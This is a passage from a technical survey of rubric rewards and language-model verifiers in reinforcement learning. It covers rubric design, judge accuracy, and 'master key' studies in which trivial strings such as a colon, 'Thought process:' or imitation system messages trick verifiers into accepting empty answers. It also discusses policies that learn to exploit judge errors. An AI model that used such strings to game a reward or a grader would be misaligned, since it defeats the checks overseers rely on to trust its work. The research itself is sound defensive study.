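Suppose the rubric for the fever question has three criteria. Listing the signs that call for urgent care has a weight of 5, giving a dose of medicine by body weight has a weight of 3, and recommending aspirin, which doctors advise against for children, has a weight of −2. The absolute weights add up to 10. The table shows the rewards for four responses and the advantages GRPO would compute from those rewards.

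| Response | Urgent signs (5) | Dose (3) | Aspirin (−2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and safe | yes | yes | no | 1.0 | +1.10 |
| Safe, but without a dose | yes | no | no | 0.7 | +0.08 |
| Complete, but recommends aspirin | yes | yes | yes | 0.8 | +0.42 |
| Blank | no | no | no | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The third response gives dangerous advice, yet it scores higher than the second, and the update makes the model more likely to produce it. If recommending aspirin had a weight of −4, the third response would score 0.67 and the second 0.75. In a weighted sum, strengths can make up for a fault unless the fault's weight is large enough, so someone has to decide in advance how bad each fault is relative to each omission. The blank response earns 0.2 for not recommending aspirin.

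Partial credit gives GRPO more to learn from. If the policy succeeds with probability *p* on each of *G* attempts, a binary reward gives the whole group the same grade with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, and GRPO then gets no learning signal from the question. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that this probability is 43% for a hard question with *p* = 0.1 and *G* = 8. When they trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries, a binary reward produced differences within a group only 6.5% of the time, compared with 44% for a reward that included a rubric. They attribute the ties to hard questions, but every rewrite failed in only 18% of groups under the binary reward, so most ties probably came from groups in which every rewrite succeeded. In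 those groups, the finer reward would be separating good rewrites from better ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate rubric judges with the majority vote of three stronger models, on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% to 93% of criteria. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on only 62% and 68%. The weaker judges erred mostly in the policy's favor. In medicine, Qwen3-30B-A3B credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 37.1% of verdicts and did the reverse in 1.0%. The paper calls these figures false positive and false negative rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, because they add up to 100% with the agreement rate. Of the criteria that the panel rejected, the judge must therefore have credited more than 37.1%.

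The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point measure of agreement with human graders, about the same as human graders' agreement with each other. Gupta and Joshi cite a harder test, which used the more difficult half of a set of disputed criteria. In that test, 18 judges ranged from 55.7% to 84.8% in balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

### Rubrics as Rewards

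Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built a full training method on this idea at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Having experts write a separate rubric for each of tens of thousands of prompts would have been expensive, so they gave a language model each question with a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria that could be understood without specialist knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote them for about 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics average 7.5 items.

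Each item has one of four labels. *Essential* items are facts or safety checks without which a response is supposed to be invalid. *Important* items cover key reasoning and completeness, *Optional* items are useful but not required, and *Pitfall* items describe common mistakes. The model also proposed numerical weights, but the researchers replaced them for training with one fixed value per label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

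One medical prompt describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends about 150, because correcting too fast can harm him. The rubric has two Essential items (the formula and the safe dose), three Important ones (the reason for a partial correction, the working, and the patient's data), one Optional item and one Pitfall. With the fixed values, the maximum score is 5.3. If a response recommends the full 780 and the judge credits its formula, working and patient data, it scores 2.4, for a reward of 0.45. Leaving out the safe dose was supposed to invalidate the response, but that item accounts for only 19% of the maximum reward.

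Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways of computing the final score. Under *explicit aggregation*, the judge marks each item separately, and a formula adds up the results and divides by the plain sum of the weights. They say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that every weight can be positive, which makes the result the same as with the absolute-weights formula. Under *implicit aggregation*, the judge sees the whole rubric at once and returns a rating from 1 to 10, and how much each item counts is left to the judge. With 16 responses per prompt, the explicit method needs about 120 verdicts for an average rubric, and the implicit method 16 ratings.

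Not all the pitfalls in the published examples follow the positive phrasing. The instructions for writing medical rubrics call for descriptions that begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric is that the response does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection. A judge that reads this literally would mark the item as met when the warning is missing, and a weight of +0.9 would then reward the omission. The pitfall in the science example is worded as a requirement to avoid a certain mistake, so a positive weight works as intended. A judge that sees the whole rubric can probably tell from the label which way an item should count, which may be one reason implicit aggregation did better overall. Sign errors can lower scores sharply. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which negated rubrics reduced a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics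 did much less damage.

### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubric rewards with two simpler rewards from the same judge. In one, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 with no further guidance, and in the other it rated the response against a reference answer. The main medical test was HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

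Implicit aggregation achieved relative gains over the unguided ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Its improvement over the reference-based judge was small. A variant that applied the same four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, to every prompt did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics.

In a more controlled comparison, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The table gives the resulting scores.

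| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method outperformed the reference-based judge by only 0.3 points, though they call the difference significant. A reference answer alone improved on unguided ratings by 7.8 points, a rubric alone by 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference by 12.0. The benefits of references and rubrics overlap, since both show the judge what a good answer should contain.

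Small differences in these results do not mean much. The configuration in which o3-mini writes rubrics from reference answers seems to appear in two comparisons, scoring 35.9% in one and 37.2% in the other. In the second comparison, removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the Essential items lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls made no difference because a model has trouble predicting the most likely mistakes. The inconsistent phrasing may also explain this.

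GPT-4o-mini also scored the medical tests, so a policy that had learned what this particular judge rewards would have looked better in testing too. In the later study by Mahmoud and some of the same researchers, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the stronger panel on 17% of medical criteria, and a policy can learn to exploit such errors. The GPQA-Diamond result is less vulnerable to this because the questions are multiple-choice, but the gain there was much smaller.

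The evidence that rubrics help weak judges is mixed. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four judges, rubrics raised the score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter judge and by 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one. When the judges instead had to choose between an answer that clinicians had approved and a deliberately worsened version of it, rubrics improved every judge's accuracy, and the smaller judges gained the most.

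A judge can give a better reward even if it does worse on a static test. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, but produced better policies when used for training.

### Who writes the criteria

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most work on rubric rewards takes the rubric as given and studies only how to use it. Writing the rubric is a large part of the expense. For HealthBench, clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. In the comparison above, training on human-written rubrics did no better than training on rubrics that a model derived from reference answers, although physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test.

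This does not remove the need for experts. Much of their work had gone into the references, since licensed clinicians had vetted an ideal answer for 4,203 of the HealthBench prompts. When models wrote the rubrics without any reference, the trained policy scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, depending on which model wrote them, and GPT-4o's rubrics did best. Rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, half a point below those from o3-mini. Giving o3-mini a reference answer raised the score by more than that.

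A short reference answer is of limited use for writing a rubric. One science prompt asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and its reference answer is a single sentence that says ethanol. The rubric has seven items, so the model that wrote it must have supplied most of the content. The prompt also asks about "immulcifiers", evidently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the rubric has an Important item for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. A response could lose credit for saying that immulcifiers don't exist.

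*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) proposes a more structured way for a model to write the rubric from the instruction alone. The model first works out what the user wants and how a response could seem relevant but still fail. It then separates *hard rules*, which a response must not break to be acceptable, from *principles*, which it can satisfy to varying degrees. Hard rules address the weakness in the fever example, where a dangerous recommendation was only one term in the sum. The model may keep a criterion only if very different kinds of good responses could meet it, which guards against a rubric that just describes a single ideal answer.

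Bansal and colleagues use experts more sparingly. Specialists grade about 100 rewritten queries on a scale from 0 to 2 and explain their grades in terms of four qualities, such as whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent. The researchers turn these explanations into one rubric with four weighted criteria and check that a judge using it ranks other rewrites the way the specialists do. The judge can then grade any number of rewrites without more expert time. One rubric is enough here because every prompt sets the same task, but Gunjal and colleagues' four general criteria were too vague for varied medical questions.

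Fixed lists are better suited to principles that apply to every request, and the AI companies' own methods in Shan and Shao's survey take this form. They place OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment in the same class as Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of guiding a model's feedback with written principles. Both apply one set of principles to all inputs. The survey also mentions Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 OpenAI method that turns written rules directly into rewards for safe behavior.

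### Giving the judge the reference itself

If a good reference answer exists, a developer could show it to the judge instead of a rubric. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this on open-ended requests with 11 open models as judges. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote the references. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the researchers counted how often it agreed with human annotators on five datasets.

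Adding a reference to two existing prompts raised average accuracy by about two points. Shi and colleagues gained more by also telling the judge how to use the reference, for example to check facts against it. Accuracy was 73.7% with their own prompt without a reference and 79.1% with the reference and these instructions. The 6.8-point improvement they highlight is relative to an older prompt that scored 72.3%, so part of it comes from better wording. Agreement between judges also rose from 76.6% to 81.4%.

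Shi and colleagues then used the method in training. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate references from the larger DeepSeek-V3. Each model then judged pairs of its own responses using the reference, and learned from its choices through *direct preference optimization*, a method that raises the probability of the preferred response without a separate reward model. This second stage raised scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended requests, by 20.2 and 17.1 points over imitation alone. They also trained models whose judge saw no reference. The reference-guided models beat these by only 5.3 and 3.6 points, so most of the improvement came from preference training itself.

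When the judge sees a reference, the instructions discourage content that goes beyond it, so a response with a useful point that the reference lacks may lose to a more ordinary one. A good rubric avoids this problem. It can allow different good answers, provided its author separates what the task requires from what the reference happens to contain.

### Grading the steps behind a correct answer

Rubrics are also useful in mathematics, where checking the final answer doesn't assess the reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on final answers alone and had four annotators read the solutions whose final answers were correct. Many of these solutions were unsound. In some, the model tested a few cases and declared a general rule. Others were right by coincidence, as when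 someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In a *miracle step*, the solution jumps from confused or irrelevant work to the correct result with no derivation.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorized some answers from its original training data. They made it answer each problem without reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solutions. This is consistent with memorization, though they acknowledge that it is only a correlation. An answer-based reward reinforces recalling a memorized answer as strongly as writing a valid proof.

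Their remedy replaces the answer check with a rubric for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, writes criteria that target the observed faults, for example by requiring an explicit link between steps, and is told to allow any valid method. A small model, which the researchers trained on Gemini's scores, then reads the problem, the rubric and the whole solution and gives a score from 0 to 10. It detected unsound solutions with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model of the same size that had only a general list of faults. Still, 17.6% of the solutions that received a 10 from the rubric-based model were unsound.

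After 200 steps of training on 9,000 problems, the policy's solutions contained 50 miracle steps with rubric-based training, compared with 175 with answer-based training. Rubric-based training also increased the share of AIME 2024 problems for which the policy found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, from 26.7% with answer-based training to 62.6%. If unsound solutions with correct answers also count, the shares are 57.9% for answer-based training and 83.9% for rubric-based training. However, errors that do not affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer solutions, which leave more room for slips.

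Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged whether the final solutions were sound, so a policy that had learned to write what Gemini scores highly would look better than it was. Mang and colleagues checked Gemini's judgments against human annotations and found good agreement, with no bias toward the rubric-trained model. They could not separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of having such a strong teacher. The rubrics did save money, because writing them took one call to Gemini per problem, while the researchers estimate that having Gemini directly score the steps of about ten solutions would take around 200.

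### Combining rubrics with automatic checks

An answer check can be one item in a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines items checked by programs with items graded by a judge. If a response has to contain a particular option letter or time of day, a tag sends that item to a program along with the correct value. The judge grades the items that require an understanding of language. The model that writes the rubric can choose only from programs suited to the task, so it cannot, for example, assign a text-matching program to an item about the position of an object in an image.

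Bansal and colleagues instead calculate two rewards for each response and take a weighted average:

$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1 - a)\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

The first term comes from a program that runs the rewritten query and checks how high the passages containing the answer rank. The second is the score on the experts' four criteria. Compared with sparse rewards, the combination improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7%. Although the method is meant for financial documents whose relevance only specialists can judge, the researchers tested it on Natural Questions, a collection of general questions with known answers.

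A third way to combine rewards is to use different ones for different prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how skills transfer between the two kinds of training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 chat requests or an equal mix of both. A rule-based verifier graded mathematics in some runs. For chat they used a learned reward model, not a rubric judge. The first two score columns are for mathematics and the last two for open-ended requests, all in percent.

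| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Both, reward model for all | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Both, verifier for mathematics and reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Training on chat improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hard AIME problems. Training on mathematics helped much less with open-ended requests, and using more varied questions did not change this as long as a verifier supplied the reward. When General-Verifier graded questions from many subjects, the policy scored 35.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same questions raised that score to 47.8% and changed the mathematics scores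 by no more than 1.5 points.

This is evidence that open-ended quality needs a separate reward, but it does not show that a rubric judge would transfer to mathematics equally well. A rubric covers only what its author wrote down, whereas a preference model rewards whatever people tend to like, which may include sound reasoning. The runs also lasted only 60 rounds of updates, which left less time for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured in learned reward models.

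In the mixed runs, using the verifier for the mathematics half raised MATH500 by 2.4 points and lowered AlpacaEval 2 by 7.5. Yin and colleagues had to divide the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them near the verifier's scale of 0 to 1. GRPO's normalization would remove such a difference in scale between prompts, but not between rewards that are added together for the same response, as Bansal and colleagues do. In that sum, the reward that varies more from one response to the next has more influence on the update, whatever weight the developer intended.

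## Trivial answers that language-model verifiers accept

A language-model verifier often accepts a single colon as the answer to a question whose reference answer is 42, whereas a rule-based verifier rejects it because the two strings do not match. Researchers measure this weakness with *static tests*, which do not involve training a policy. They choose an answer that contains no solution, show it to a verifier with many questions and their reference answers, and count how often the verifier accepts it. The results do not need labeling because the answer is wrong for every question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

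Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, call a trivial string a *master key* if verifiers accept it as the answer to many different questions. They began looking for master keys after one of their training runs collapsed into stock phrases that the verifier kept rewarding.

### Ten strings and twelve judges

Zhao and colleagues tried each of ten trivial answers, or keys, on 18,252 questions from five sets. Four of the keys are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are phrases that might open a solution: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The question sets were Su and colleagues' exam questions from many subjects, open-ended questions from NaturalReasoning, grade-school problems from GSM8K, high-school problems from MATH, and AIME problems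 from 1983 to 2024.

Every general-purpose judge received the question, the response and the reference answer, with the same instructions to compare the final answers and reply with only YES or NO. The judge was supposed to reply NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete, so a response containing only a colon should have been easy to reject. Purpose-built checkers used their own prompts. The table gives the false positive rate in percent, averaged over the ten keys. The last column gives the highest rate for any single key on any of the five sets.

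| Judge | Exam questions | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
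| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Su and colleagues' checker | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

Qwen2.5-72B, which Su and colleagues had used to provide rewards and to grade their final tests, accepted two-thirds of empty answers. The commercial models did much better, but even o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 37.3% of the GSM8K problems. The other three of the twelve judges were a smaller Llama model, which did nearly as badly as the large one, and two judges that Zhao and colleagues had trained to resist master keys.

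Acceptance rates vary widely between strings and datasets, which the averages obscure. General-Verifier almost never accepted a full stop, a comma or the word "Solution", but it accepted a blank space for 66.8% of the MATH problems and "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the AIME problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for none of the exam questions but for 57.7% of the MATH problems. A policy in training can settle on whichever string works, so the highest acceptance rate is more relevant than the average.

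Small changes in wording also affect how often a verifier accepts a trivial answer. GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" for 36.6% of the GSM8K problems and "The solution" for 7.6%. A developer who blocked the ten original strings would therefore still have to deal with many similar ones. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports that automated search has since found many more such strings.

### Accurate judges can still be easy to fool

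Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. Zhao and colleagues had five people grade real answers to 500 of the questions, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with them almost as well as GPT-4o did (Cohen's kappa was 0.88 and 0.90, respectively). On VerifyBench, a public test of verifiers that are given a reference answer, the two models were 94.3% and 94.2% accurate. Yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted master keys more than four times as often as GPT-4o did.

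Ordinary tests of a verifier use models' attempts to solve problems, and nearly all of these attempts contain an answer to compare with the reference. A verifier can therefore do very well on these tests without having learned how to handle a response that contains no answer.

Language-model verifiers also tend to accept wrong answers that are genuine attempts at the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on 500 MATH problems in which one verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

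### Size, written reasoning and the question

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 judges of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found no steady trend between size and how often a judge accepted master keys. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers hardly agreed with GPT-4o's (kappa was 0.10), so its low acceptance rate was of little value. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, then rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Agreement with GPT-4o was high from 7 billion upward, so Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized judges.

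They also tried two changes to the judges. In one, the judge reasoned in writing before each verdict, and the final verdict was the majority of five. In the other, the judge replied directly, as before, but did not see the question. The table shows the average false positive rate over the ten keys, in percent, for two Qwen2.5 models.

| Question set | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and voting | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and voting | 7B, no question |
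|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Reasoning and voting helped the larger model on three sets and hurt it on two. They made the smaller model worse on all five, and on GSM8K the rate at which it accepted trivial answers rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved on every set, and the 70-billion-parameter version improved on all but GSM8K, where its rate rose from 83.4% to 96.7%.

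The results do not separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting. If verdicts are independent, majority voting makes an error rarer when each verdict has less than a 50% chance of making it, and more common when the chance is above 50%. For example, if each of five verdicts accepts an empty answer with probability 0.2, the majority accepts it about 6% of the time. If the probability is 0.8, the majority accepts it about 94% of the time. Averaging suited Zhang and colleagues' GenRM because its typical error was a slip in one check that the others did not share.

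Removing the question was more effective. It cut the larger model's rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, and to zero on GSM8K and AIME. On NaturalReasoning, however, the larger model still accepted half of the empty answers. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere, since a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The angle problem described earlier shows that a judge can need the question in mathematics too.

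### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues offer a preliminary hypothesis for the high rates of the largest models. They noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes did not follow the instruction to compare the response with the reference, and instead solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own solution. If large judges tend to do this, they will output YES whenever their own solution matches the reference, whatever the policy wrote. Removing the question would prevent this, which fits the sharp drops in the table.

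Zhao and colleagues also tested four models with written reasoning, and all four accepted fewer master keys as the problems got harder across the three mathematical sets. The rate fell from 87.6% on GSM8K to 51.6% on MATH and 4.2% on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 77.9% to 42.5% and 7.9% for the small Llama model. These results are also consistent with a judge that solves problems for itself, because it would reach the reference answer less often on hard problems. In each family, the larger model, presumably the better problem solver, accepted more master keys than the smaller one on all three sets.

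But the hypothesis doesn't explain all the results. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4 Sonnet both accepted more master keys on AIME than on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 70.5% of Su and colleagues' exam questions, although it could solve fewer than a quarter of the college-level ones. It also accepted half of the empty answers on NaturalReasoning when it was given no question. A weaker version of the hypothesis might fit some of this evidence. Perhaps the judge only checks whether the reference looks like a reasonable answer to the question, which takes less skill than solving it.

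Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, provide indirect evidence that judges' own answers influence their grading. They took factual questions, replaced each reference with a wrong one, and wrote one candidate answer to match the original and another to match the replacement. The judge was told to grade against the reference it was given, so it should have accepted the candidate that matched the replacement and rejected the other. On SciQ, a set of science questions, replacing references at random reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 92.7% to 35.1%.

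The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer that the judge itself treated as correct. This suggests that the judges could do the task but gave their own knowledge priority over the reference. Larger models were generally no better, and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. However, the main error in these tests was rejecting answers that matched the reference, and master keys produce the opposite error. The experiment therefore supports only the part of the hypothesis that judges let their own knowledge override the comparison.

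### Verifiers that reason and verifiers that only decide

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of deceptive answers on 16 open verifiers. They devised 13 types of answer and randomly drew one example of each type for each of 471 problems from DeepscaleR. Some types have no content, such as single symbols or a string of 1,000 random characters. Others contain a claim that they are correct, for instance that someone has verified the answer step by step. Others imitate a verdict or an instruction from the system that runs the judge. The table gives the percentage of these answers that selected verifiers accepted, with the average over all 13 types in the last column.

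| Verifier | Single symbols | Random characters | Claims to have checked | Imitation system messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 | 5.5 | 77.9 | 41.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 32.1 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 1.7 | 12.3 |
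| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5 | 10.6 | 27.6 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The two xVerify models, the only discriminative verifiers in the test, accepted almost none of the deceptive answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that discriminative verifiers are much more robust than generative ones, and that all generative verifiers are highly vulnerable. The second claim is too strong, because Qwen2.5-72B, a generative verifier, accepted only 1.2% of deceptive answers on average, although it accepted 10.0% of the imitation system messages. Models specialized in mathematics did worst. At each size tested, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 accepted several times as many deceptive answers as the general version.

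They give two reasons for the difference between the two kinds of verifier. One is that a generative verifier writes text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that text. In an example from their training runs, the reference was 0.3 and the policy's entire answer was an opening brace. R1-Distill-Verifier, which they had fine-tuned themselves, took the number from the reference and described the policy's answer as a set containing only 0.3. It then argued that this set is equivalent to the number and accepted the answer.

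The other reason is that the two kinds of verifier are trained differently. A discriminative verifier learns only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so it should learn to ignore features that don't affect correctness. A generative verifier learns to produce long texts, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it more easily picks up misleading associations, such as one between a confident style and a positive verdict.

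Combined with Zhao and colleagues' results, the evidence favors training as the explanation. Their general-purpose judges had to reply with only YES or NO, so there was no intermediate text to steer, yet Qwen2.5-72B still accepted two-thirds of the master keys. Su and colleagues' checker also gives only a verdict. The model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 12.6% of master keys before the training and 1.1% after. The two versions used somewhat different prompts, so the training may not account for all the improvement. Still, a short output seems to offer little protection to a model that hasn't been trained to grade.

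Training a model to grade does not guarantee that it will be harder to fool either. Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 written judgments with correct verdicts. It became more accurate on real answers, but the average share of deceptive answers it accepted rose from 12.3% to 18.8%, and the share for imitation system messages rose from 1.7% to 32.5%. Huang and colleagues describe the model as more fragile after training, but their prompts may have contributed. In their accuracy tests, they showed the question to trained verifiers but not to untrained ones. If they did the same here, only the fine-tuned model saw the question, and Zhao and colleagues found judges easier to fool when they see it.

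### Why studies disagree about the same judge

In Huang and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-72B accepted single symbols for 0.4% of the problems. In Zhao and colleagues' test on MATH, the same model accepted a comma for 77.3%, a full stop for 78.6% and a colon for 86.6%. The two tests used similar problems, so the difference must come mainly from how each group used the model.

The two studies' prompts differed in three main ways. Zhao and colleagues showed the judge the question and required an immediate verdict. For untrained models, Huang and colleagues normally showed only the two answers, let the model reason, and told it to reject a nonsensical answer such as a random string. They probably used the same prompt for the deceptive answers, but they do not say so explicitly.

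Leaving the question out of the prompt is enough to explain most of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues removed it and changed nothing else, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on MATH fell to 2.8%. Reasoning is a less likely cause, since reasoning and voting left the rate at 81.0% when the prompt still included the question. The warning about nonsensical answers may have helped a little, but the other prompt had a similar instruction to reject incomplete solutions.

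This explanation would also explain why size had a different effect. In Huang and colleagues' test, larger general Qwen2.5 models were less vulnerable, with averages of 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.2% at 14 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues found that vulnerability rose among the largest models, but it did not rise here, as one would expect if the rise depends on the model being given the question.

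Averaging over many strings can also hide a serious weakness. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used the same 471 problems but only one fixed string for most types of answer. Qwen2.5-7B accepted a lone opening brace for 69% of the problems and "Thought process:" for 86%. Huang and colleagues had drawn from several symbols and reported an average acceptance rate of 8.3% for the same model. The two studies' prompts may also differ, but Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's rate can differ from the average for its type by as much as 67 percentage points.

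A disagreement over purpose-built checkers is harder to resolve. Li and colleagues retested Zhao and colleagues' ten trivial answers and counted a question if any of the ten fooled the judge, which should give higher rates than testing each answer separately. They found that General-Verifier was fooled on 0.00% of AIME questions, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found 87.0% with "Thought process:" alone. For Omni-Judge, a checker for competition mathematics, they found no more than 0.34% on any set, compared with Zhao and colleagues' rates of up to 54.1%. One possible cause is that Li and colleagues read the verdict from the judge's first word, which may not show General-Verifier's verdict because it reasons before deciding.

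A false positive rate depends on the judge, its prompt, and how a script reads the verdict. Developers who use a judge from a published test with their own prompt cannot assume that the published rate still applies.

### Newer judges

The judges tested by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues date from 2024 to mid-2025. Li and colleagues repeated the ten-key test and included three somewhat newer families of open models. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of the ten keys fooled the judge.

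| Judge | Exam questions | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.3 | 97.9 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 79.2 | 98.3 | 82.9 | 81.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.7 | 92.2 | 60.7 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.6 | 98.7 | 68.0 | 32.7 |

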